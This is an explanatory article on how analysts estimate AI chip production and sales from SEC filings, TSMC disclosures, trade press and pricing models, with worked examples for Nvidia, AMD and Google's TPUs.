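# Tracking the AI hardware supply chain through company filings, trade press and export-control notices

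## How an AI chip is made and what the public can see of it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run artificial-intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. The supply of AI chips limits how much computing power AI companies can add in a year. Nvidia alone reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

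No company or government publishes a full account of how many AI chips factories make each quarter, who receives them, or which input limits production. Researchers and analysts outside the industry infer this from documents written for other purposes, such as accounts for shareholders, factory plans, export rules and court papers. They need to know how a chip moves through the supply chain, because each firm's records cover only its own step.

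### From design to data centre

Nvidia and AMD design their own accelerators. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to *Methodology*, the documentation for a dataset on chip components by the research group Epoch AI. None of these designers owns a factory that can make the processors, so they send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

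In a fabrication plant, or "fab", TSMC prints many copies of the processor onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. Each copy cut from the wafer is a die. TSMC labels each node, or generation of its manufacturing process, in nanometres, and the leading AI chips of 2024 and 2025 came from its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre families. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and its most important machines come from one Dutch company, ASML.

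The processor needs memory beside it that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking several memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and CNAS attributes the drop in their number to repeated cycles of overbuilding and bankruptcy.

Packaging then joins the processor and the memory. In its CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process, TSMC mounts processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. The memory has to be on hand before this step can start. If the joining fails, the manufacturer usually loses the processor die and the memory along with the package.

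Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and HPE, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, build the finished chips into servers and racks with networking and cooling. The largest buyers are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, followed by companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing power. A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be unused because the building or power supply for it isn't ready. CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of capacity running in mid-2026, compared with 4.2 gigawatts under contract, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of 42 companies' disclosures by SEC-API.io, which sells access to company filings.

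Any calculation has to account for how long these steps take. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold about 10 weeks after its processor wafer is finished, with a plausible range of 8 to 14, and about 8 weeks after packaging starts, with a range of 6 to 10. Neither figure includes the weeks the wafer spends inside the fab.

Suppose a company sells 130,000 chips in the second quarter of a year, 10,000 in each of 13 weeks. The wafers for the chips sold in the first ten weeks left the fab before the quarter began, so 100,000 of the chips, or 77 percent, came from first-quarter wafers and only 30,000 from second-quarter ones. The chips sold in the first eight weeks, or 62 percent of the total, were also packaged in the first quarter; Epoch AI uses a round two-thirds. When sales are growing, an analyst who compares each quarter's chip sales with the same quarter's wafers will understate how much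 capacity AI chips are using, because chips for the next quarter's larger sales are already in the fab and on the packaging line.

### Binding constraints

A binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the input whose shortage limits output. In an invented example, a company has enough processor dies for 100 chips in one quarter, enough HBM for 80 and enough packaging slots for 60. It can make 60 chips, and the remaining 40 dies and 20 chips' worth of HBM go into stock. Doubling the supply of dies would not raise output, but each extra packaging slot would allow one more chip until output reached 80, when HBM would become the bottleneck. An outsider who knew only the number of dies would estimate output at 100 chips, which is two-thirds too high.

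The limit can therefore move without any supplier cutting production, and in the real supply chain it moved more than once between 2023 and 2026.

The real case is harder than the invented one for two reasons. First, chips differ in what they need. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and its later B300 carries 288, so memory for 360 H100s equips only 100 B300s. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* therefore warns that chip counts alone do not show which part of the supply chain is limiting production. Second, AI chips share capacity with other goods. CNAS describes how AI companies got more wafers and memory for years by outbidding makers of phones and computers. While they can still outbid others, total factory capacity does not yet limit AI chip production, though it may well limit phone production.

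The main constraint also differs between companies. In late 2025 Microsoft named energy as its main concern, while in early 2026 OpenAI's executives said that their main concern had shifted from power to chips. The two constraints interact, because a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand.

### Who has to disclose what

Most of the hard numbers come from filings that securities law requires. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires domestic listed companies to file an annual report on Form 10-K, a quarterly report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters, and a current report on Form 8-K when certain events occur. The largest companies must file the 10-K within 60 days after the period ends and the 10-Q within 40. An 8-K is generally due within four business days after the event, according to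 the accounting firm PwC. The quarterly accounts, unlike the annual ones, are unaudited.

Companies usually publish headline results before the quarterly report. Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October 2026, and the company released its figures in an 8-K 23 days later, on 17 November. The 10-Q, which has the detailed notes, was due by 4 December. Regulation FD bars companies from giving important information to selected investors first. Nvidia lists its blogs and its LinkedIn, Facebook and X accounts among the places where it may publish such information, so a researcher who reads only the filings can miss some of it.

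The notes in a company's filing can change what a headline number means. Purchase commitments are sums a company has contracted to pay suppliers for goods not yet delivered. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, to $390 billion by October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the November 8-K. The total is better evidence of how long a shortage Nvidia expects than of next quarter's output. In its 10-Q for the quarter to 26 July, when the total was $279 billion, Nvidia (2026) scheduled only $92 billion for the rest of that fiscal year and $175 billion for the two years after. It also wrote that the commitments were mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, and that in some cases it could cancel, reschedule or adjust the agreements before placing firm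 orders.

US filing rules do not cover the whole supply chain. TSMC is a foreign private issuer, so it files no quarterly 10-Q and has four months after year-end to file its annual report, Form 20-F (Troutman, *2026 SEC Filing Deadlines*, 2025). As of August 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three HBM makers, did not file with the SEC. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, do file, but their inventories do not include their unfinished AI chips, which are held by outside manufacturers.

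In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their quarterly reports (10-Qs) with a single half-yearly report, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). On 24 November it was still a proposal, and a group of Wharton professors was arguing that the SEC had overstated the benefits, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). If Nvidia or AMD took up the option, outsiders would get two sets of detailed accounts a year instead of four.

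Governments publish another kind of record. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may export listed goods to without a licence. The table compares these and the other main sources.

| Source | What compels or motivates it | What it reveals | How late it arrives | Why it may mislead |
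|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-K (annual report) | US securities law | Yearly revenue, inventory by stage of production, purchase commitments, risks | Up to 60 days after year-end for large companies | Revenue by business line, seldom by chip model |
| 10-Q (quarterly report) | US securities law | The same items for the quarter, in less detail | Up to 40 days after quarter-end | Unaudited; no separate report for the fourth quarter |
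| 8-K (event report) | US securities law | Headline results, large deals, write-downs | Generally four business days after the event | Management chooses what to put first |
| TSMC's monthly revenue | Taiwanese rules for listed companies | Total sales for the month | By about the 10th of the next month | No split by product or customer; exchange rates and shipping dates move it |
| TSMC's quarterly split by node | TSMC's own practice towards investors | Each node's share of wafer revenue | About two weeks after quarter-end | Phone and computer chips use the same nodes; TSMC gives no wafer prices |
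| Earnings calls | Investors expect them; executives want to keep investors' confidence | Shortages, product timing, next quarter's outlook | Usually the day of the results | Sellers gain from talk of strong demand; answers are often vague |
| Fab schedules | Permits, subsidies, the wish to reassure customers | A rough ceiling on output in later years | Years ahead of production | Dates slip, and a new fab takes time to reach full output |
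| Trade press and analysts' notes | Readers and paying clients | Packaging capacity, prices, each customer's share of orders | Anything from months ahead to months behind | Anonymous sources with interests of their own; outlets repeat one another |
| Export rules and the Entity List | BIS has to publish the rules it enforces | Which chips need a licence, which buyers the government suspects | Rules at once; listings often long after the conduct | They show what is barred and leave open what was shipped |
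| Tenders, leaked orders, court records | Procurement rules; leakers' motives; prosecutors' need to set out a charge | Chip models, quantities, prices, names of buyers | Tenders before purchase; court papers often a year or more after the events | A tender is no proof of delivery; courts see only the schemes that investigators caught |
| Customs data | Governments collect duties and trade statistics | Value and weight of goods by category and country | Around a month | Categories mix AI chips with other goods; one chip may cross several borders; smugglers mislabel |

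How much weight a statement deserves depends partly on whether a company makes it in a filing or on an earnings call. In SEC-API.io's survey, 30 of the 42 companies mentioned a shortage of supply or capacity, but only five (Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Dell and HPE) did so in the filing itself. The other 25 mentioned it only on the earnings call. SEC-API.io attributes this to lawyers reviewing filings while nobody reviews spoken answers. That seems right but incomplete. Lawyers also favour listing every conceivable risk, so a filing can overstate a problem too.

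Statements that seem to conflict can also both be true. The same survey calls packaging the one link in the chain that is easing, then quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, telling investors in July 2026 that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. In the survey's figures, the packaging shortfall narrows from about 20 percent to about 10 percent by the end of 2026, which would still leave too little capacity to meet demand.

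Order figures need particular care because they may overstate demand during a shortage. After the pandemic, chip buyers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough, manufacturers expanded to meet them, and much of the demand turned out not to exist.

Some quantities have no official source. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end estimates from outlets such as SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes and interpolates linearly from one year-end to the next.

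### From accounts to chip counts

The calculations that use these sources share a small vocabulary.

**Fiscal quarters.** Companies choose their own accounting years. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 26 April gives the company's year-end as the last Sunday in January, so its fiscal 2027 falls almost entirely in calendar 2026. TSMC reports by calendar quarter. To compare the two, an analyst has to redistribute Nvidia's revenue. The calendar third quarter of 2026 has 92 days, of which 26 fell in Nvidia's fiscal second quarter (data-centre revenue $89.0 billion) and 66 in its fiscal third ($107.6 billion). Both fiscal quarters ran for 91 days. Spreading revenue evenly over the days gives

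89.0 × 26/91 + 107.6 × 66/91 ≈ $103.5 billion,

about 4 percent less than the fiscal third-quarter figure. Sales do not really arrive evenly, so this is only an approximation.

Fiscal quarters can also differ in length. Nvidia's fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. The company forecasts total revenue of $130 billion for that quarter, 12 percent more than the $115.8 billion of the quarter before. Revenue per week would rise by about 4 percent, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

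**Average selling price** is revenue from a product divided by the units sold. Outsiders mostly use it to estimate units, by dividing known revenue by an assumed price. TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which makes about 400,000 wafers at Epoch AI's central price of $20,000 each. Any error in the assumed price changes the estimate, which would be 471,000 wafers at $17,000 and 364,000 at $22,000.

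The **bill of materials** is the itemised cost of the parts and processing in one chip. Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, which for an AI chip is far below the selling price. An analyst therefore estimates the number of unsold chips by dividing the value of the inventory by the bill of materials, since dividing by the selling price would give far too few. Epoch AI estimates that components for the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52.1 billion in 2025, with HBM making up 60 percent, packaging 16 percent, processor wafers 13 percent and other parts the rest.

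**Yield.** This is the share of dies or packages that work after manufacture. Epoch AI puts die yields at advanced nodes at typically 50 to 85 percent, lower for larger dies, and yields for the mature form of CoWoS at 95 to 99 percent. The number of wafers behind a given number of single-die chips is

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield).

Suppose a hypothetical chip has 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 95 percent. Each wafer then gives about 40 working chips, so a million chips need about 25,000 wafers. With a die yield of 50 percent, a million chips would need about 35,000 wafers. Packaging yield also affects how much memory is needed, because the HBM in a failed package is lost.

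A **Monte Carlo estimate** accounts for uncertainty in prices, yields and delays at the same time. A computer repeats the whole calculation many times, drawing each input from its plausible range, and reports the spread of the results. Epoch AI gives most of its inputs a low, a middle and a high value, set so that the true figure should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of falling above the high value. The results are reliable only if those ranges are realistic.

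**Triangulation** means estimating one quantity by separate routes and comparing the results. Epoch AI compared its wafer counts with those of the research firm SemiAnalysis and found its own 4 to 13 percent higher in each quarter of 2025. It considers the two broadly consistent. But a gap in the same direction every quarter suggests something other than random error, and Epoch AI itself suspects that its fixed wafer price may be too low in some quarters. If SemiAnalysis's counts are right, TSMC's average price per wafer was about $22,700 in the first quarter and $22,100 in the third, both above the top of Epoch AI's range. Agreement between two estimates is also weak evidence if both start from the same number.

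The **residual** is estimated total supply minus the demand an analyst can account for. It may consist of chips for buyers nobody tracked, idle capacity, parts in a supplier's warehouse, or errors in the estimates. An analyst can't distinguish between these from the subtraction alone.

A simple count of AI chips can be misleading because the chips differ so much in computing power. Analysts often count them in **H100-equivalents** instead, so that a chip with two and a half times the computing power of Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.5. This figure depends on which kind of calculation the analyst measures, and it leaves out memory, which matters as much as speed for some uses.

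## Counting Nvidia's chips from its revenue

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates that number for every quarter since early 2022 by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia's chips are the most important to count because they made up over 60 percent of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's sales dataset in early 2026. The dataset also covered Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the combined total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

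For one chip model in one quarter, the calculation is

chips = data-centre revenue × compute share × hardware share × model's share ÷ average selling price.

Nvidia reported the first two terms until 2026. Epoch AI estimates the other three from executives' remarks, press reports and analysts' notes.

### From data-centre revenue to chip revenue

Data-centre revenue excludes gaming cards and car chips, but it includes networking, meaning the switches and cables that connect chips. Nvidia used to report "compute" and "networking" separately, so networking could simply be subtracted. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, compute was $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion in data-centre revenue, or 89 percent. Over the next three quarters it was $111.0 billion of $131.4 billion, or 84 percent. The share fell partly because Nvidia's newer racks contain more networking equipment.

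Compute revenue still includes some software and cloud services, worth about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes hardware makes up 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue. An error in that share would change the final chip count by a few percent at most.

The harder step is splitting the rest among chip models. Most of Nvidia's AI chips from these years belong to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, or its successor Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia doesn't consistently report revenue by model, but its executives often reveal enough on earnings calls to estimate the split. They put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter ending in January 2025 and at nearly 70 percent of compute revenue for the following quarter. According to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call, they put Hopper revenue at about $2 billion.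 Epoch AI counts chips together if the executives never separate them, as with the H100 and H200. It also treats sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, as zero.

### The H20 in one quarter

The H20 is a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. It makes the simplest example because Nvidia stated its revenue directly: $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025. There is no networking to remove and no share to guess. Only the price is uncertain, and Epoch AI puts it at $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, after press reports of $12,000 to $15,000 the year before. Then

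- at $13,000 each, $4.6 billion buys about 354,000 chips;
- at $10,000 each, it buys 460,000;
- at $11,400, the geometric mean of the two prices, it buys about 404,000.

The figure of 404,000 H20s counts chips sold, so it leaves out those Nvidia still held when the US government blocked their export that April. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power on Epoch AI's measure, so the 404,000 have the computing power of roughly 60,000 H100s.

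The four quarters of 2024 in Epoch AI's dataset add up to 963,000 H20s, close to the analysts' estimate of about 1 million that Reuters reported. The two figures are not fully independent, however. The analysts also estimated over $12 billion in H20 revenue, which works out at about $12,000 per chip, and Epoch AI used the same Reuters report when it chose its own price range.

Estimating the rest of Nvidia's sales in the April 2025 quarter requires more inference. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 made up about 13 percent of compute revenue, which implies total compute revenue of about $35 billion. The table splits that total without subtracting the small amount for software and cloud.

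| Chip | How the revenue is known | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia stated it | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 354,000–460,000 |
| Blackwell | "Nearly 70%" of compute | about $24.5 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 583,000–742,000 |
| H100 and H200 | What remains | about $5.9 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 197,000–268,000 |

The last row is the least reliable because any error in the rows above it carries over. If "nearly 70%" meant 68 percent, $0.7 billion would move from Blackwell to the H100 and H200, lowering the Blackwell count by 3 percent and raising the H100 and H200 count by 12 percent.

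### Where the prices come from

Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips. Some of the prices that circulate are for a single GPU, while others are for a server with eight GPUs or a share of a whole rack.

Reported H100 prices for 2024 and 2025 are mostly in the low to mid $20,000s. In September 2024, the *Financial Times* quoted an estimate of $20,000 to $23,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses a higher range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers and books the whole server as revenue. One estimate of parts costs puts an eight-GPU H100 server at 38 percent more than its GPUs alone. Server sales should raise Nvidia's average revenue per GPU by much less, since companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. If Nvidia's own servers brought in 20 percent of its data-centre revenue, as one 2023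 estimate suggests, non-GPU parts would make up less than 10 percent of the total.

For Blackwell, Epoch AI compares three routes. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The second route starts from production cost, which Epoch AI puts at about $6,400, and uses

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin),

where gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. A margin of 75 percent gives $25,600, and 80 percent gives $32,000. The third starts from the NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and the form in which Nvidia sells most of them. SemiAnalysis puts a rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and the bank HSBC at $2.6 million, or $36,000. Part of that money counts as networking revenue, perhaps as much as 18 percent, so the compute revenue per GPU is lower.

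Epoch AI estimates a price of $35,000 to $40,000 per chip from rack prices, then widens the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it fairly calls "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300, it adds 10 to 20 percent, mainly for memory. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, which would add $6,000 to the price if memory costs $15 per gigabyte and the margin is 75 percent.

Epoch AI then uses a Monte Carlo simulation to turn these ranges into ranges for the chip counts. For the third quarter of 2024, it estimates 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90 percent interval from 676,000 to 930,000. For the H20 in the same quarter, it gives a middle value of 274,000, with a proportionally wider interval from 212,000 to 354,000. Across all chip makers, the upper end of most intervals is about twice the lower end, and Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures.

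### Huang's figures for Hopper and Blackwell

In late 2025 Huang disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped through October 2025, excluding China, and how much revenue Hopper had earned. This gave outsiders a rare chance to test such estimates. The table compares his figures with the ones Epoch AI derived from revenue.

| | Huang | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
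| Blackwell GPUs | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Hopper revenue | $100 billion | about $126 billion | +26% |

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell package contains two processor dies, and according to small print on the slide, Nvidia counted each die as a GPU. By that count, an NVL72 rack holds 144 GPUs. Customers, analysts and Epoch AI count each package as one GPU, which makes the figure 3 million. A reader who missed the small print would have concluded that Epoch AI had found fewer than half of the chips. The small print also covers Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so later announcements need the same check.

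The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. His figures imply an average of $25,000 per GPU. At that price, the $126 billion that Epoch AI attributes to Hopper would mean about 5 million GPUs, too many to round to 4 million, whereas at $30,000 it would mean 4.2 million.

The two revenue figures imply different prices, and Epoch AI doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Besides rounding, it suggests that some of the $126 billion may be income from servers or software, or from sales of the A100, Blackwell or the L40. L40 sales can't explain much of the $26 billion gap, since one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of them for 2023. Rounding could explain more of the gap. If "4 million" stood for anything from 3.5 to 4.5 million, $100 billion would imply a price of $22,000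 to $29,000, and $126 billion would imply $28,000 to $36,000. These ranges overlap slightly, at a little over $28,000.

Blackwell is the better test because Epoch AI did not adjust its Blackwell prices to fit. Rounding doesn't explain the shortfall. Even if Huang had rounded up from 5.5 million dies, Nvidia would still have shipped 2.75 million GPUs. Epoch AI also thinks the head of a listed company would more likely round down.

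Either Epoch AI assigned too little revenue to Blackwell or it assumed too high a price. Nvidia's own remarks imply that Blackwell revenue was at most about $104 billion. Compute revenue from February to October 2025 was $111.0 billion. In the April quarter, $4.6 billion of this came from the H20 and about $5.9 billion from the H100 and H200. H100 and H200 sales rose in the July quarter, so they brought in at least another $5.9 billion, and Hopper revenue in the October quarter was $2 billion. Subtracting these amounts leaves about $93 billion for Blackwell, and the January quarter adds $11 billion.

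Dividing $104 billion by 3 million GPUs gives about $34,500 each. Epoch AI's middle prices, weighted by its mix of B200s and B300s, average about $39,000, so most of the error seems to come from the price. Epoch AI raises this possibility, along with the related one that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumes. An analyst who kept using the higher prices would undercount Blackwell chips by more than a tenth.

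### Extending the count into 2026

The revenue note in Nvidia's accounts has divided data-centre sales by type of customer since the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended in April 2026. For the October 2026 quarter, secwatch.observer lists $60.1 billion from "Hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". An analyst using that breakdown has to assume how much of the revenue came from networking. If compute made up 80 to 89 percent, as in recent years, compute revenue was between $86 billion and $96 billion. At $40,000 per GPU, the difference between those two estimates is about 240,000 chips.

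Companies can also move between the new categories. In the July quarter, Nvidia moved one unnamed company from the second group into Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and restated the earlier figures to match.

Analysts also need new price estimates for new products. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) reported for Tom's Hardware that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. That figure can take the place of the earnings-call remarks, but analysts can't convert it into a chip count until they have a reliable price per GPU. Shilov also reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, so a price collected in 2026 may soon be out of date.

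### Commitments, stock and customers

The same accounts also contain evidence about chips that Nvidia has not yet sold. Its supply commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026. A year earlier they were $50.3 billion, according to a copy of the company's financial commentary posted by Boardroom Alpha. They grew nearly eightfold over that year, while quarterly revenue doubled. Almost half of the increase came in the quarter to July 2026, when commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion.

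These sums are a poor guide to future output, as a comparison with Nvidia's costs shows. In July, Nvidia scheduled $92 billion for the second half of its fiscal year. Its reported revenue and gross margin imply that the goods it sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion. Its forecast for the January quarter, $130 billion of revenue at a margin of 71 to 72 percent, implies about $37 billion more. The total is about $66 billion, so at least $26 billion of the $92 billion must be for something other than that half-year's sales, such as parts for later products or payments for factory capacity.

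For the following year, the error is in the opposite direction. The $87 billion that Nvidia had scheduled for fiscal 2028 would cover little more than two quarters of costs at the January quarter's rate. Unless sales fall sharply, Nvidia will have to buy far more than that. The yearly schedule shows how much supply Nvidia had reserved by July, so an analyst who used it as a production forecast would expect a collapse in fiscal 2028.

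Inventory gives a nearer view. Nvidia's stock grew from $21.4 billion to $31.6 billion between January and July 2026, but the growth was uneven:

| Stage | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion |

Finished goods fell while sales were rising, and at the July quarter's rate of cost they would have lasted about 26 days. Unsold chips were evidently not piling up. The tripling of raw materials is harder to interpret. Nvidia may have stockpiled scarce parts such as memory before it needed them, or it may have been waiting for some other input before it could use them. The accounts don't list the materials, so they can't settle which. (The same figures help in estimating how much packaging Nvidia needs, a calculation that belongs with TSMC's capacity.)

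Customers were also paying earlier, which suggests that Nvidia's products were hard to get. Payments that Nvidia had received but not yet earned rose from $160 million in January to $2.8 billion in July.

The accounts contain less information about who the buyers are. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, but not to name it. Nvidia applies the test to its direct customers, which include server makers and distributors as well as cloud companies. A customer with 16 percent of revenue could be a manufacturer building servers for several cloud companies, and a cloud company that buys through several manufacturers might not appear at all.

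These shares are unstable. Three direct customers provided 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue over the six months to July 2026, yet only one customer reached 10 percent in the second of those two quarters. At least two of the three must therefore have bought less than $9.6 billion each in that quarter, after buying roughly $13 billion or more each in the quarter before. Nvidia's total revenue rose 18 percent between the two quarters. Nvidia doesn't explain the change, but because AI chips were in short supply, it seems more likely that orders moved from one server maker to another than that these buyers wanted fewer chips.

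Money owed to Nvidia is more concentrated among a few customers than its sales are. Five direct customers accounted for 70 percent of unpaid bills in July, and Nvidia gives some buyers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay. Nvidia can therefore record revenue from a chip long before it receives the cash.

Nvidia also finances some of the demand for its own products. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI data-centre campus in Ohio. In return, the campus will use Nvidia hardware almost exclusively. Nvidia had also committed $36 billion to rent computing capacity from AI cloud companies that buy its chips, an obligation that shrinks as those companies rent the capacity to others. These commitments don't change the count of chips already shipped, but they make Nvidia's future sales somewhat weaker evidence of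 what its customers can afford on their own.

### AMD's combined revenue

AI chip sales are harder to estimate for AMD, Nvidia's main rival on the open market, because its accounts are less detailed. AMD reports one figure for data-centre revenue, which combines its Instinct AI GPUs with its EPYC processors, the general-purpose CPUs that run ordinary servers. Analysts have to divide that total roughly in half with little to guide them, whereas for Nvidia they start by removing a networking share of 10 to 20 percent.

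Epoch AI based its 2024 estimates of AMD's quarterly GPU revenue on two company disclosures. AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year, out of $12.6 billion for the data-centre business, and that MI300 revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimated the other quarters by assuming that the GPU share of data-centre revenue rose steadily from about 30 percent to 47 percent. The annual total is fairly reliable, but the quarterly split is mostly interpolated.

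Epoch AI had no such annual figure for 2025, and the GPU share also changed during the year. New export controls stopped sales of the MI308, AMD's chip for China, and demand for the MI325X was weak, so Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the GPU share to between 25 and 40 percent in the second quarter. It raised the estimate in the third quarter, after AMD launched the MI350 series. Total data-centre revenue rose by $1.1 billion between those two quarters. Better GPU sales probably explain most of the rise, but CPU sales may also have been strong or weak, and the total doesn't separate the two.

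Epoch AI's documentation gives two ranges for AMD's third-quarter GPU revenue, $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion in the text and $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion in the accompanying table. The difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in either range. If the table is right and every GPU came from the MI350 series, at $22,000 to $30,000 each, AMD sold roughly 57,000 to 109,000 of them. The top of that range is 1.9 times the bottom, compared with 1.3 times for the H20, whose revenue Nvidia had stated. AMD was still selling older chips at about half the price, so the true range is wider.

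Prices also vary more between AMD's customers. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 for an MI300X, while other estimates go as high as $15,000. Epoch AI estimated the price of an MI300A at $6,000 to $7,500 by dividing the cost of El Capitan, a US supercomputer, by the number of chips in it.

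## Estimating Google's and Amazon's chips from their suppliers' accounts

Analysts can start from chip revenue for Nvidia and AMD, which sell their chips, but Google and Amazon mostly keep theirs. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, it makes no sale, and the chip's cost is included in capital expenditure along with buildings, power equipment and Nvidia GPUs. Both companies rent their chips out through their cloud businesses, but the rent arrives over several years and depends on use, so it is hard to convert into a number of chips. A successful chip can even reduce capital expenditure. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects Trainium to save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" once the company uses it at scale.

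Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, also orders their production from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI estimates what Google spent from the AI chip revenue that Broadcom reports each quarter. Dividing that spending by an estimated price gives the number of TPUs, much as dividing Nvidia's revenue by a price gives the number of GPUs.

### What Google paid Broadcom

Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in fiscal 2024. Its executives said on earnings calls that custom AI chips made up roughly 65 to 70 percent of such revenue, with networking products making up the rest. Broadcom had two main customers for custom chips that year, Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, a figure it disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. So

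Google's spending = AI revenue × custom-chip share − Meta's spending,

which gives

- at 65 percent, 12.2 × 0.65 − 0.99 ≈ $6.9 billion;
- at 70 percent, 12.2 × 0.70 − 0.99 ≈ $7.6 billion.

Epoch AI rounds this to between $7 billion and $7.5 billion. Meta may have spent some of its money on networking products, in which case the subtraction removes too much, but by at most $1 billion.

For 2025 the custom-chip total is about $13 billion, or 65 percent of $20 billion, but Google's part of it is less certain. Epoch AI estimates it in three ways. First, if Google's spending with Broadcom grew as fast as its capital expenditure, by roughly 75 percent, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Second, estimates that Google provides about 90 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue imply about $12 billion. Third, other analysts' models give $11 billion to $13 billion. The top of the first range is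 almost certainly too high, because it would leave nothing for Meta or anyone else. The three estimates are also not fully independent, since the first carries forward any error in the 2024 figure and the analysts behind the other two probably started from the same Broadcom revenue.

### Building a price from cost and margin

Google doesn't disclose what it pays for a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates the price from the bill of materials. It adds up the costs of the processor die, the HBM, the CoWoS packaging, and a remainder that covers power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing. It leaves out networking because Broadcom counts that separately. It then divides the total by one minus Broadcom's gross margin to get the selling price. At a margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. Epoch AI used the same method for Nvidia's Blackwell as one of three checks,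 but its TPU estimate depends almost entirely on this method.

| TPU | Production cost | Middle price to Google | Computing power (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.33 |

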